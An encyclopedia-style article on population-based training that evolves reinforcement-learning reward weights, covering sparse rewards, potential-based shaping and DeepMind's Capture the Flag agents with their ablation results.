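# Population-based training that evolves the reward weights of reinforcement-learning agents

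## Rewards, shaping and the problem of rare feedback

In population-based training of reward weights, an automatic search, rather than a person, sets how much reward a reinforcement-learning agent earns for each kind of event. A population of agents learns in parallel. At intervals, the search replaces weaker agents with copies of stronger ones and makes small random changes to the copied settings, so reward settings associated with winning tend to spread. In the best-known case, the AI laboratory DeepMind trained a population in 2018 to play Capture the Flag, a team game within the video game Quake III Arena. Researchers later applied the idea to simulated football players, agents for the shooter game Doom and robot hands.

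The method addresses an old problem in reinforcement learning. The outcome people want from an agent, such as winning a match, often happens too rarely to guide its training, and the extra rewards that designers add to compensate can train it to do something else.

### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most modern agents the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

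The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, a reward function that attaches a number to each such transition, and a discount factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1. The agent's aim in training is to maximise the return, the sum of all later rewards with each one shrunk according to its distance in time:

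r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives two reasons for discounting future rewards: it makes the agent favour rewards that come soon, and it allows for uncertainty about the distant future. An optimal policy has the highest expected return under a given reward function, so changing the rewards can change which policy is optimal.

A hyperparameter is a setting of the training process that this learning does not itself adjust. The learning rate, which fixes how far each update moves the network's parameters, is one example, and γ is another. A reward weight is the number that says how much one kind of event adds to the reward. (Engineers also call a network's parameters its weights, but those are a different set of numbers.)

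### Sparse rewards

A Capture the Flag match lasts five minutes and the DeepMind agents acted fifteen times a second, so each player took 4,500 actions before the result was known. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) report in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* that a baseline agent learned nothing when trained on that result alone, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

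Part of the explanation is the credit assignment problem. If a team wins, the same +1 follows all 4,500 of a player's actions, including both the decisive run with the flag and ten seconds spent facing a wall. The useful actions would stand out only as a statistical tendency over a very large number of matches. Discounting makes the problem worse. The DeepMind agents had a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a reward loses half its value for every 69 steps of delay, which is less than five seconds of play. At the first step of the match, the final result is worth only 0.99⁴⁴⁹⁹ of its full value, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

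Sparse rewards also make learning hard to start. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes the simplest kind, which is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. All failed attempts then have the same return, so nothing distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless try, and the agent has to reach the goal once by chance before it can begin to learn. The problem is slightly milder in a match between two teams, since one of them usually wins, but untrained players seldom carry a flag home, and a match without captures is a draw worth 0.

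Agents can learn from sparse reward in some games. OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-a-side battle game Dota 2, was trained with a long list of extra rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a small experiment in which the developers switched these extra rewards off. To their surprise, the agent still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, though it needed far more games. It played the opening less well and learned to coordinate fights nearer the end of the game, roughly where one would expect a reward given at the end to have the most effect. The DeepMind result therefore shows only that a win-or-loss signal was too sparse for that agent, game and training budget. In other settings, such a signal may work but require much more training.

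### Shaping rewards

The common remedy for rare feedback is a shaping reward, an extra, more frequent reward for things that seem to lead towards the goal. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple functions.

In games, shaping usually assigns a set reward to each useful action or event. The agents in *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a study of a small real-time strategy game, got +10 for winning, −10 for losing, +1 for harvesting a unit of resource, +1 for producing a worker, +0.2 for constructing a building, +1 for every valid attack and +4 for each combat unit. Three combat units therefore earn more than a victory, and the developers acknowledge that an agent can collect more shaped reward from other good behaviour than from winning. Much larger rewards for winning and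 losing might solve this, but the developers avoided them because, anecdotally, large reward values make learning algorithms perform worse.

The standard example of shaping gone wrong is a simulated bicycle. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent rewarded for riding towards a goal, but not penalised for riding away, rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's 2016 lecture, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical version. Each step incurs a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns +2 and a step back −1, for a total of +1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this pair of steps forever and earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) give a football example,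 in which a robot is rewarded for reaching the ball and the accumulated reward for touching it exceeds the reward for scoring.

### The potential-based shaping theorem

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add a shaping reward without this risk. (Evan Porteus had published a similar result in 1975, according to *Reward Shaping*.) The designer assigns to every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which is a rough estimate of how good the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the training adds

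F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. The agent gains when it moves to a better state and pays when it moves to a worse one.

On Klassen's road, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3, so a step forward and back totals −2, the same as without shaping.

The general proof is short. Add up the discounted shaping rewards along any course of play from s₀ to s_T. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second, once discounted, contributes −γΦ(s₁). The two cancel, and so does every other intermediate term, which leaves

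γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term shrinks to zero if play goes on indefinitely, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence because it does not choose where it starts. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) concludes that returns with and without shaping differ by a constant that does not depend on the policy, so the best policy remains the best. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which matters in practice because training rarely finds the optimum.

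When an episode ends after a finite time, the first term does not vanish by itself, so the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added.

The theorem also has a converse, which people sometimes overstate. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that no other form of shaping that depends only on the transition is safe for all environments, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying every reward by a positive constant. A particular shaping reward may still be harmless in a particular game, but showing this requires enough knowledge of the game.

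Two later extensions are relevant to populations of agents whose rewards change as they train. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during learning, provided that each step subtracts the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and adds the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. They also showed that when several agents share an environment, shaping of this form preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no single agent gains by departing.

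### Why payments for events are different

Suppose an agent gets +1 whenever it tags an opponent, which in Capture the Flag sends the opponent back to base. This reward is not potential-based shaping. Under potential-based shaping, two stretches of play with the same length, starting state and ending state must earn the same total shaping reward, even if the agent tags an opponent in only one of them. With the fixed +1, the stretch with the tag earns more.

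The two end states do differ, because the scoreboard now shows an extra tag, so a designer could define the potential as the number of tags so far. Each new tag would then earn about +1. But the potential must be zero when the match is over, so the last step would cancel everything the agent had earned by tagging. Ordinary rewards for events are never cancelled, so an agent can earn a high total from them while losing the match.

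Jaderberg and colleagues used Quake III Arena's own points table as the hand-set reward for some of their baselines. It gives a player 6 points for capturing the flag and 1 for tagging an opponent, or 2 if that opponent was carrying the flag. It deducts nothing when the opponents make a capture. Six tags are therefore worth as much as one capture, and with γ at 0.99, a capture twelve seconds away is worth no more than a single tag now. Tagging opponents generally helps a team to win, so the table may reward roughly the right behaviour, but there is no theorem for calculating how far off it is.

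Designers reward events anyway, because events are easy to list and a good potential is hard to find. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy would achieve from each state. Someone who could write down that function for Capture the Flag would have little need to train an agent. OpenAI's team said that their Dota 2 reward was loosely modelled on potential-based shaping and that the method's guarantees did not apply.

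### Setting the weights by hand or by search

Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that designing and tuning reward functions is often the main challenge in getting reinforcement learning to work. Tuning by hand means choosing events, guessing a weight for each, and training an agent to see what it does, with a new training run for every change. The weights also interact. In Dota 2, a kill brings gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own, so the developers gave killing an enemy hero a reward of −0.6 to bring the total down. They also found that the late game produced so much more reward than the early game that learning concentrated on it. They corrected this by cutting every reward, except the one for winning or losing, by 40 percent for each ten minutes of play. However, they set the formula for a hero's health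 once and never tuned it, and the weights in *Gym-μRTS* had very little tuning.

Evolving reward weights means letting a search set these numbers and judging them by the real goal. People still choose the events and the fitness, which is the score that stands for success, such as the share of matches won. In an inner loop, each agent learns by reinforcement from its own weighted sum of events. In a slower outer loop, the search compares whole agents by their fitness and alters the weights. Weights that produce agents who tag often but lose their matches tend to disappear, along with the agents trained on them. The win-or-loss signal was too sparse to train a large network, but it is much better suited to the outer loop, which has only a handful of numbers to choose and can judge them over many matches. The search does not need the potential-based form, but it also gives up the guarantee that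 came with it. Winning more matches is evidence that the weights are useful for training, but it does not prove that the best policy for those weights is also the best at winning.

### Two senses of "internal"

Jaderberg and colleagues call the evolved reward an agent's "internal reward" to distinguish it from the points that the game awards. The reward comes from a look-up table with thirteen entries, one for each kind of event, such as picking up the flag or being tagged. When an event occurs, the training code looks up its entry and passes the number to the learning algorithm, which uses it to adjust the network. The table is separate from the network, but each agent in the population has its own, and the search copies the table and network together.

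A goal could also be internal in the sense that the network itself represents it and uses it to choose actions. The thirteen numbers in the table do not establish that such a goal exists. A negative weight on being tagged may produce a policy that dodges well, but a network can dodge well without representing being tagged as something to avoid. Information about the internal reward did reach DeepMind's network, which received the previous step's reward as an input and was trained in part to predict rewards and estimate the return to come. But a network can predict a quantity without pursuing it, and finding out whether this one pursued anything would require tests of the network and its behaviour.

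## How population-based training changes reward weights

DeepMind researchers introduced population-based training (PBT) in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) as a general way to choose hyperparameters while networks train. PBT can tune a reward weight in the same way as a learning rate. For some Atari agents in that paper, it tuned one reward weight, which set how much an "intrinsic" reward, generated inside the agent, counted alongside the game score. The 2018 Capture the Flag agents had a table of such weights.

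### The algorithm

PBT compares networks by their fitness, which may be impossible to train on directly. In the 2017 translation experiments, the fitness was the BLEU score, which rates a machine translation by its overlap with human translations. The fitness can differ from the objective that training improves, but the two should tend to rise together.

A run starts with a population of networks, each with its own random parameters and settings. Every member then repeats this cycle:

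1. Train the network for a while with its current settings.
2. Evaluate its fitness. For the game-playing agents, this was the mean score over the last ten episodes.
3. When enough training has passed since the last comparison, compare the member with others in the population. The game-playing agents waited between 1 million and 10 million steps.
4. If the member is doing badly, overwrite its network and settings with those of a better member.
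5. Make small random changes to the copied settings and continue training from the copied network.

The members can train at different speeds. Each one saves its network and latest score to a shared store, and reads the others' scores from there when it is due for a comparison.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried several versions of the fourth step. In truncation selection, a member in the bottom fifth of the ranking copies a random member of the top fifth. In a binary tournament, each member picks another at random and copies it if its score is better. A stricter version of the tournament also requires a statistical test to confirm the difference. For the fifth step, they usually multiplied each setting by 1.2 or 0.8.

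A toy problem in the same paper shows what copying contributes. The goal is to maximise

Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²),

which peaks at 1.2 when both parameters are 0. The learners cannot train on Q. They train on 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), where h₀ and h₁ are settings, much like reward weights. There are two learners, both starting with θ₀ and θ₁ at 0.9. One has settings (1, 0), so it reduces θ₀ to 0 and leaves θ₁ where it was, for a final Q of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The other has settings (0, 1) and makes the mirror-image mistake. With PBT, the weaker learner copies the better one's solution every four steps and slightly changes its own direction of improvement, and the pair reaches the peak. Most of the gain came from copying, and mutation added only a little.

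A PBT population can improve by spreading its best networks even if the settings stay mediocre, so improvement alone doesn't show that PBT found better rewards. A 2017 experiment separated the effects of copying networks and changing settings, using populations of 20 agents on four levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments. Averaged over the four levels, independent runs with random settings scored about 58. Copying networks alone scored 55, changing settings alone scored 43, and full PBT scored 68. In that test, at least, the improvement depended on doing both.

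### A schedule of settings

The usual alternative is a sweep, in which the developer starts many separate runs, keeps each run's settings fixed, and picks the best result at the end. Bad runs use as much computing as good ones, and no run benefits from another's results. A developer tuning by hand can use the results of earlier runs, but has to do the runs one after another. PBT takes about as long as a single run, because it tries new settings on networks already partly trained.

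In the 2017 paper, PBT beat random sweeps on all three groups of games when both used the same number of agents and the same amount of training. Average performance relative to humans rose from 93 to 106 percent on DeepMind Lab, from 147 to 181 percent on four Atari games, and from 36 to 39 percent on small StarCraft II tasks. Populations of 10 or fewer agents gave erratic and sometimes worse results, while 20 to 40 were enough for a consistent gain.

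A sweep also looks for one setting to use throughout, whereas PBT produces a schedule. Take an agent at the end of a run and trace its lineage back through all the copies. Its network trained for a while under settings h₁, then under h₂, and so on to the last, h_T:

θ_final = step(… step(step(θ_initial | h₁) | h₂) … | h_T)

θ stands for the network's parameters, and a "step" is a stretch of training. The number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of stretches, so nobody can try them all. PBT builds a schedule piece by piece, keeping what has worked best so far. This greedy procedure can miss schedules whose benefits appear only later.

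PBT can find unusual schedules. In the translation experiments, the learning rate started small, jumped by a factor of about a thousand and then decayed, much like the schedule experts had designed by hand. The rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, rose almost tenfold, fell and then slowly rose again. Jaderberg and colleagues also took the final settings from a PBT run on DeepMind Lab and kept them fixed for a whole run, which worked less well than letting them change.

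The evolved reward weights an agent has at the end of training are only the last of several sets that shaped its network. In Capture the Flag, for example, the reward for picking up the flag was large early on and smaller later. A new agent trained from the start with the final reward weights might never learn what the original learned under the earlier ones.

Agents in a final population also share much of their history. When the 2017 team drew family trees for two of their experiments, all the surviving agents in each descended from a single initial agent. The number of founders with surviving descendants can only fall during a run, because copying can eliminate a founder's line but cannot create a new one. Thirty agents ending a run with similar reward tables are therefore much weaker evidence than thirty separate searches reaching the same result.

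### The two-level problem

The Capture the Flag paper describes the training as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. With some of the notation simplified, they are:

J_inner(π_p | w_p) = E[ w_p(ρ_p,0) + γ w_p(ρ_p,1) + γ² w_p(ρ_p,2) + … + γᵀ w_p(ρ_p,T) ]

J_outer(w_p, φ_p | π) = E[ P(agent p's team wins) ]

π_p = optimise(J_inner, w_p, φ_p)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the agent's number in the population, from 1 to 30 |
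| π_p | the policy of agent p; π alone stands for the policies of the whole population |
| ρ_p,t | the game-points signal for agent p at step t, which identifies the event that has just happened |
| w_p | agent p's reward table, which converts that signal into a reward |
| γ | the discount factor, fixed at 0.99 |
| T | the last step of the match |
| φ_p | agent p's other evolved hyperparameters, such as its learning rate |
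| E | an average over maps, teammates, opponents and the players' random choices of action |
| P | a probability, with a draw counting as a coin toss |

The first line is the goal of the inner loop and the second is that of the outer loop. The third line connects them, since a reward table can affect the win rate only through the policy trained with it.

J_outer measures wins and must not include the agent's total internal reward. If the search compared agents by internal reward, multiplying every positive weight by 10 would look like a great improvement, and the weights would inflate. When agents are compared by wins, larger weights help an agent only if they make it play better.

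Following the third line literally would require a complete training run for every table of reward weights the search tests. PBT approximates this with less compute by changing the table of a partly trained agent, continuing its training and judging the agent by its later results. Those results are only indirect evidence about the current table, because they also reflect what the network learned under earlier ones.

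### Copying and mutation in Capture the Flag

Each training match has two teams of two. The training code picks one agent at random and then three different agents, favouring those close to the first in skill. An agent that the first would beat half the time is about seven times as likely to be picked as one it would beat five times in six. Agents learn more from close matches, but these matches pull every agent's raw win rate towards one half, which makes it a poor measure of who is stronger.

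Jaderberg and colleagues therefore compared agents by Elo rating, a skill score used in chess that takes account of the strength of the opposition. They assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If ψ_i and ψ_j are the ratings of two agents, the estimated probability that a team of two copies of agent i beats a team of two copies of agent j is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2(ψ_i − ψ_j)/400)).

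The 2 appears because each team has two copies of the same agent. An agent rated 100 points above another has an estimated win probability of 76 percent. Such matches never occur in training, where the four players are always different agents. The fitness is therefore a prediction based on mixed teams, and it doesn't account for how well or badly particular agents play together.

At intervals, the training code compares each agent with another drawn at random from the population of 30. If the agent is sufficiently weaker, it receives a copy of the other's policy, reward table and hyperparameters. Each copied value then has a 5 percent chance of changing by 20 percent, up or down, except that the hyperparameter controlling how often the slower part of the network updates gets a new random value between 5 and 20 instead. After mutating, the agent must play 1,000 games before it can mutate again,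 which gives the policy time to respond to the new rewards.

The 2018 preprint is unclear about how much weaker an agent must be before it copies another. It says that copying takes place if an agent's estimated win probability is "less than 70%", and that "the losing agent" then copies the better one. But an agent with a 65 percent chance of winning meets this condition while being the better of the two. Perhaps the weaker agent copies the stronger whenever it is behind, and the 70 percent figure has little effect. Or perhaps it copies only when the stronger agent has at least a 70 percent chance of winning, which requires a lead of about 74 rating points. With a lead of 50 points, the stronger agent has a 64 percent chance, so copying would take place under the first rule but not the second. The first rule would respond faster to real improvements, but also to noise in the ratings.

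### What the mutations can reach

A mutation multiplies a weight by 1.2 or 0.8, so it can never turn a reward into a penalty, turn a penalty into a reward, or bring a weight to exactly zero. People chose the signs at the start, positive for events such as capturing the flag and negative for events such as being tagged. The search could change how heavily being tagged was penalized, but it could not make being tagged a reward, even if rewarding it would sometimes have helped.

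The sizes of the weights are easier to change. Four upward steps of × 1.2 roughly double a weight (1.2⁴ = 2.07), and three downward steps of × 0.8 roughly halve it (0.8³ = 0.51). One step up and one down leave it slightly smaller, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the two directions are equally likely, a typical weight therefore shrinks slowly even when it has no effect on winning. After eleven steps in each direction, it would be at about 64 percent of its initial value (0.96¹¹). A gradual decline in one weight does not by itself show that selection favoured lower values.

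A mutation step changes only 0.65 of the thirteen reward weights on average. About half of all copies (0.95¹³, or 51 percent) keep exactly the same reward weights as their parent, though their learning rate or some other hyperparameter may have changed.

The length of training also limits how often the weights can change. Each agent played about 450,000 games, which Synced (2019), a technology news site, equates to roughly four years of play. With a wait of 1,000 games after each mutation, each of the 30 places in the population can have at most about 450 mutation steps, or 13,500 in total. On average, a given weight at a given place would then change at most about 22 times, and fewer if the agent holding that place seldom lost a comparison. A lineage can collect more changes because it can spread to a place where the wait is already over.

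Starting values matter a good deal because the initial size of a weight was a random number between 0.1 and 10, and crossing that range by mutation takes 26 upward steps. Early on, much of the search may consist of choosing among the tables of weights that the agents started with. The preprint's formula has only one random scale, with no index for the event. If the researchers drew it once per agent, all thirteen weights started at the same size, so a tag was worth as much as a capture and every difference between the weights had to come from mutation. Raising the capture weight alone to six times the tag weight would then take ten upward steps.

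Doubling all the reward weights preserves the ratios between them and leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still affect learning. The Capture the Flag agents trained on several objectives, including one that encourages varied actions and others that train the network to make predictions. Doubling the rewards makes earning them count for more relative to these other objectives. Two sets of weights with identical ratios can therefore produce different agents, and the search may select a larger or smaller scale simply because it helps the network learn.

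### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers and ignores discounting. Two agents play against similar opponents with teammates who make no tags or captures. The chaser makes 12 tags and 1 capture in every game, while the attacker makes 3 tags and 3 captures. Both teams concede 2 captures, so the chaser's team loses 2–1 and the attacker's team wins 3–2.

Suppose a capture is worth 6 and a tag is worth x. Any penalty for conceded captures is the same for both agents, so we can ignore it. The chaser earns 12x + 6 per game and the attacker earns 3x + 18. These are equal when 9x = 12, or x = 4/3. Training on the internal reward favours attacking when x is below 4/3 and chasing when x is above it.

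| Value of a tag | Chaser's reward | Attacker's reward | Higher internal reward | Wins the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 21 | attacker | attacker |
| 1.2 | 20.4 | 21.6 | attacker | attacker |
| 1.44 | 23.28 | 22.32 | chaser | attacker |

Two upward mutations of the tag weight are enough to reverse the preference. Only the ratio between the two weights matters here, so the preference also reverses if the capture weight falls twice, to 3.84, or if the tag weight rises once and the capture weight falls once. Such combinations are likely to occur somewhere in a run with thousands of mutation steps.

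Suppose a population of attackers has a tag weight of 1, and two mutations raise it to 1.44 in one lineage. The agent has inherited an attacker's network, so at first it keeps attacking and winning. While its Elo rating stays high, a weaker agent may copy both its network and its tag weight. The faulty reward can thus spread for a while because the network still has skills it learned under a better reward.

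Reinforcement learning then trains the agent on the new reward. Chasing earns 0.96 more per game than attacking, or about 4 percent, so the change may be slow. As the agent turns into a chaser, its internal reward, which the inner loop is meant to increase, goes up while its win rate goes down. Its rating falls too, and once it is 100 points behind the attackers, its estimated chance of beating one of them is 24 percent. If its next comparison is with an attacker, the training code overwrites both its network and its reward table, which removes the weight of 1.44 from that place in the population.

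Selection can also correct a population whose initial reward weights favor the policy that wins fewer matches. If every agent is a chaser with a tag weight of 1.5, a single downward mutation gives 1.2, and at that weight attacking earns more reward than chasing. The mutated agent still has to learn to attack by trial and error. If it does, it wins more matches, and other agents begin to copy it.

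Any tag weight below 4/3, though, favours the attacker. Weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.2 therefore lead to the same win rate unless one of them makes learning faster. Which one appears in the final table can depend on chance mutations and on which networks carried them. So a final tag weight of 1.2 and a capture weight of 6 would not show that a tag contributes a fifth as much to winning as a capture.

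## The Capture the Flag agents

DeepMind's agents had thirteen reward weights, compared with two in this example. *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) appeared in *Science* a year after the preprint.

### The game

The team with more captures at the end of a match wins. A player makes a capture by touching the flag in the opponents' base and carrying it back to their own base. If a team's flag has been taken, the team must get it back before it can score.

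A tagged player returns to base and drops any flag they were carrying. If a player from the flag's own team touches it first, it returns straight to its base, but an opponent who reaches it first can pick it up and carry it onward.

Each agent sees an 84-by-84-pixel image of the game from its own position and chooses among 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Teammates have no shared controller and no way to communicate outside the game. Every match takes place on a randomly chosen map, either an indoor maze or open, hilly ground with rocks and cacti. The developers rotated the mazes at random so that the agents could not navigate by the sky. They kept some maps out of training to use in tests.

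### The thirteen events

The reward table has one entry for each event in this list. The last column gives the full set of Quake points, which some of the baselines use as their hand-set reward.

| Event | Sign of the evolved weight | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent tags the agent while it carries the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it does not carry the flag | − | 0 |
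| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| The teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| The teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| The teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| The agent tags an opponent who carries the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent who does not carry the flag | + | 1 |
| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
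| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

The Quake points reward six events and ignore the other seven, including every event that hurts the agent or its team. If an agent picks up the flag, an opponent tags it on the way home, and the opponents return the flag, the agent earns +1 under the Quake points. With the evolved table's signs and every weight given a magnitude of 1, it earns +1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

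People chose these events and signs before training began, so capturing the flag was already on the list with a plus sign. The win-or-loss signal could only change how much a capture counted relative to the other twelve events. The search also couldn't reward behavior missing from the list, such as staying close to a teammate, unless that behavior helped bring about listed events. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) give the agents more credit in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's own summary on its website. They write that the agents learn everything from one signal per match, whether their team won, and that the internal reward lets them "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag".

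### The starting weights

The preprint gives the initial weight for event i as

w_i = ε × p_i, with ε drawn from LogUniform(0.1, 10).

Here p_i is the sign from the table, +1 or −1. A log-uniform draw is as likely to land between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10.

The symbol ε has no event number in the formula, which suggests one draw per agent rather than one per event. According to the sentence that introduces the formula, the researchers sampled the initial rewards independently for each agent. That fits this reading, but it would also be true if every event had its own draw.

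With one draw, the agents' starting tables differed only in scale, so early selection could favour larger or smaller rewards but not a preference for captures over tags. With separate draws, the agents would have started with a wide range of preferences. About 19 percent of them, or five or six out of 30, would have started with a reward for captures at least six times their reward for tags.

The equal weights that come from a single draw could also have discouraged beginners from touching the flag. Suppose every weight has size 1 except the one for picking up the flag, which has size a. A successful raid earns a for the pick-up and 1 for the capture. A failed raid earns a − 2, as the agent pays once when an opponent tags it and once when the opponents return the flag. If raids succeed with probability q, the average reward is

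q(a + 1) + (1 − q)(a − 2) = a − 2 + 3q.

With a = 1, raids have a positive expected reward only if more than a third of them succeed. An untrained agent that nearly always loses the flag would learn to leave it alone. With a = 2, even a raid that is certain to fail brings no net penalty, and four upward mutations are enough to reach that value. This calculation leaves out discounting and everything the other players might do, and the researchers did not test it. But it suggests one way a large reward for picking up the flag could help weak players and become less necessary later.

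### How the weights and the play changed

The fall in the pick-up weight during training would fit this explanation. Jaderberg and colleagues found that as this weight fell, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents capturing the flag both doubled.

The preprint plots only those three weights, and the animated chart in DeepMind's 2019 post also shows only some of the thirteen. The plot omits the weight on the agent's own captures, so it doesn't show how the evolved weights on captures and tags compare. The table lists two kinds of tag, and it is unclear from the caption which one the curve represents. The caption also labels the magnitudes "relative" without a reference point. If they are shares of the total, a share could double partly because other weights shrank.

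To see how play changed over the same period, the researchers cut recorded matches into two-second clips. They described each moment with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the teammate was in view, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the clips into 32 types of behaviour. The preprint follows three of these through training:

- Camping in the opponents' base, which means waiting there for the flag to reappear, emerged early.
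- Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.
- Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

Home defence returned late in training, when the penalty for opponents' captures was also larger, as the preprint notes. The larger penalty may well have caused the return, but the opponents were also improving, and defending against better attackers would help a team win under many different reward tables. The timing alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would hold the penalty at its early value and check whether defence still returned, but none of the preprint's comparisons fixes a single weight in this way.

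The other two behaviours are harder to explain by the reward weights. No entry in the table rewards following a teammate, yet the behaviour spread and then faded. The 2019 post attributes its decline to agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. Camping fits the large early reward for picking up the flag, since a camper is waiting to pick it up. However, the researchers saw camping only in agents with a particular kind of network. Agents with a simpler network did not camp, although their rewards had also evolved.

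The order in which the network learned to represent features of the game offers a little more evidence. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict facts about a match, such as whether the agent had the flag, from the activity inside the network. The classifiers could predict facts about the bases and about picking up the flag earlier in training than facts about tagging or the teammate's situation. The plotted weights were large in roughly the same order. However, any beginner might be expected to learn in this order, because it has to find the flag before it can do much else.

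### The reward as an input

The network receives the previous step's internal reward as an input, so mutating a reward weight changes both what the inner loop trains the policy to do and the number the network receives when the corresponding event happens.

The reward gives the network information about the game. The agents had no direct access to the list of events, so a sudden penalty could reveal that an opponent had picked up the flag on the far side of the map, although the screen also displays the status of the flags. If all the positive weights are equal, the network can infer from a positive reward only that something good has happened. If the weights differ, the size of the reward can also indicate which event it was. A set of weights could therefore help an agent win by making the reward more informative during play, apart from its effect on learning.

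The reward table therefore remains part of the agent after training ends. Anyone running the network without the table has to supply another number to the reward input, such as a constant zero, and the network would no longer receive information about events through that input as it did in training. Changing one weight in a finished agent could also alter its play without further learning, to a degree that would depend on how heavily the network relies on that input.

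### Testing the parts separately

An ablation is an experiment that removes part of a system to see what the part contributed. Jaderberg and colleagues trained five versions of their agent, once on indoor maps and once on outdoor maps. The last column of the table gives the average number of flags per match in "fetch", a side test described below.

| Version | Plays in training with | Reward | Network | Flags in fetch |
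|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | copies of itself | win or loss only | single-speed | – |
| Self-play, Quake points | copies of itself | Quake points | single-speed | 9 |
| PBT, Quake points | a population | Quake points | single-speed | 14 |
| PBT, evolved rewards | a population | evolved | single-speed | 23 |
| Full agent | a population | evolved | two-speed, with memory | 37 |

On the chart in the 2019 post, the self-play agent trained only on wins and losses stays near an Elo rating of 500, the rating of a player that acts at random. Self-play with Quake points levels off below strong human players. The full agent passes average humans after about 100,000 games and strong humans after about 180,000, and finishes near 1,600. The researchers usually set the scale by rating the second-strongest scripted bot at 1,000. On that scale, the Elo formula predicts that a pair of agents rated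 1,600 would beat a pair of those bots 999 times in 1,000.

That chart doesn't isolate the effect of evolved rewards, because the full agent also differs from the self-play agents in its training partners and network. The better comparison is between the two PBT versions with the single-speed network, which, according to the preprint, were trained the same way except that one used evolved rewards in place of the Quake points. Their Elo ratings appear only in charts, but the preprint does give numbers for fetch.

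Fetch is Capture the Flag without opponents, and none of the agents had trained on it. Two copies of an agent play on indoor maps they have not seen before, and their score is the number of flags they carry home. Over ten thousand matches, the agents with evolved rewards averaged 23 flags. The agents rewarded with Quake points averaged 14, the same as the game's scripted bots.

The difference of nine flags is the most specific published number supporting evolved rewards, but it comes from a narrow test. Fetch has no opponents, so nobody can tag or defend, and only four of the thirteen events can occur: a pick-up or a capture by the agent or its teammate. The test measures how well the agents find their way and divide the work, but it provides little evidence about whether the later increases in the tag reward and the penalty for opponents' captures improved play against a real team.

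The two versions also differ in which events affect the reward, as well as in whether the weights evolve. The Quake table gives seven events a weight of zero, whereas the evolved table starts with a nonzero weight for every event, with a positive or negative sign chosen by people. For example, only an agent with evolved rewards gets a positive reward when its teammate picks up the flag. Some of the nine flags might come from this longer list of rewards, even if the weights had never mutated. None of the five versions trained a population with all thirteen weights fixed at the same size, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

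Ten thousand matches give a precise average for the agents that played them, but they don't measure how much that average would vary from one population to another, since each population would have different mutations and survivors.

The researchers trained two more versions on fetch itself, with a fixed reward of +1 for picking up a flag and +1 for capturing it. These scored 30 flags with the single-speed network and 44 with the full agent's network, compared with 23 and 37 for the versions trained on Capture the Flag. The fetch-trained versions had the advantage of practising the task they were tested on. Still, two hand-set rewards were enough for a task with no opponents, so the argument for evolving the weights depends on the results from Capture the Flag, which is harder.

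### What the full agent adds

The full agent collected 14 more flags than the version with evolved rewards and a simpler network, a gain of 61 percent. Replacing the Quake points with evolved rewards produced a similar gain of 64 percent.

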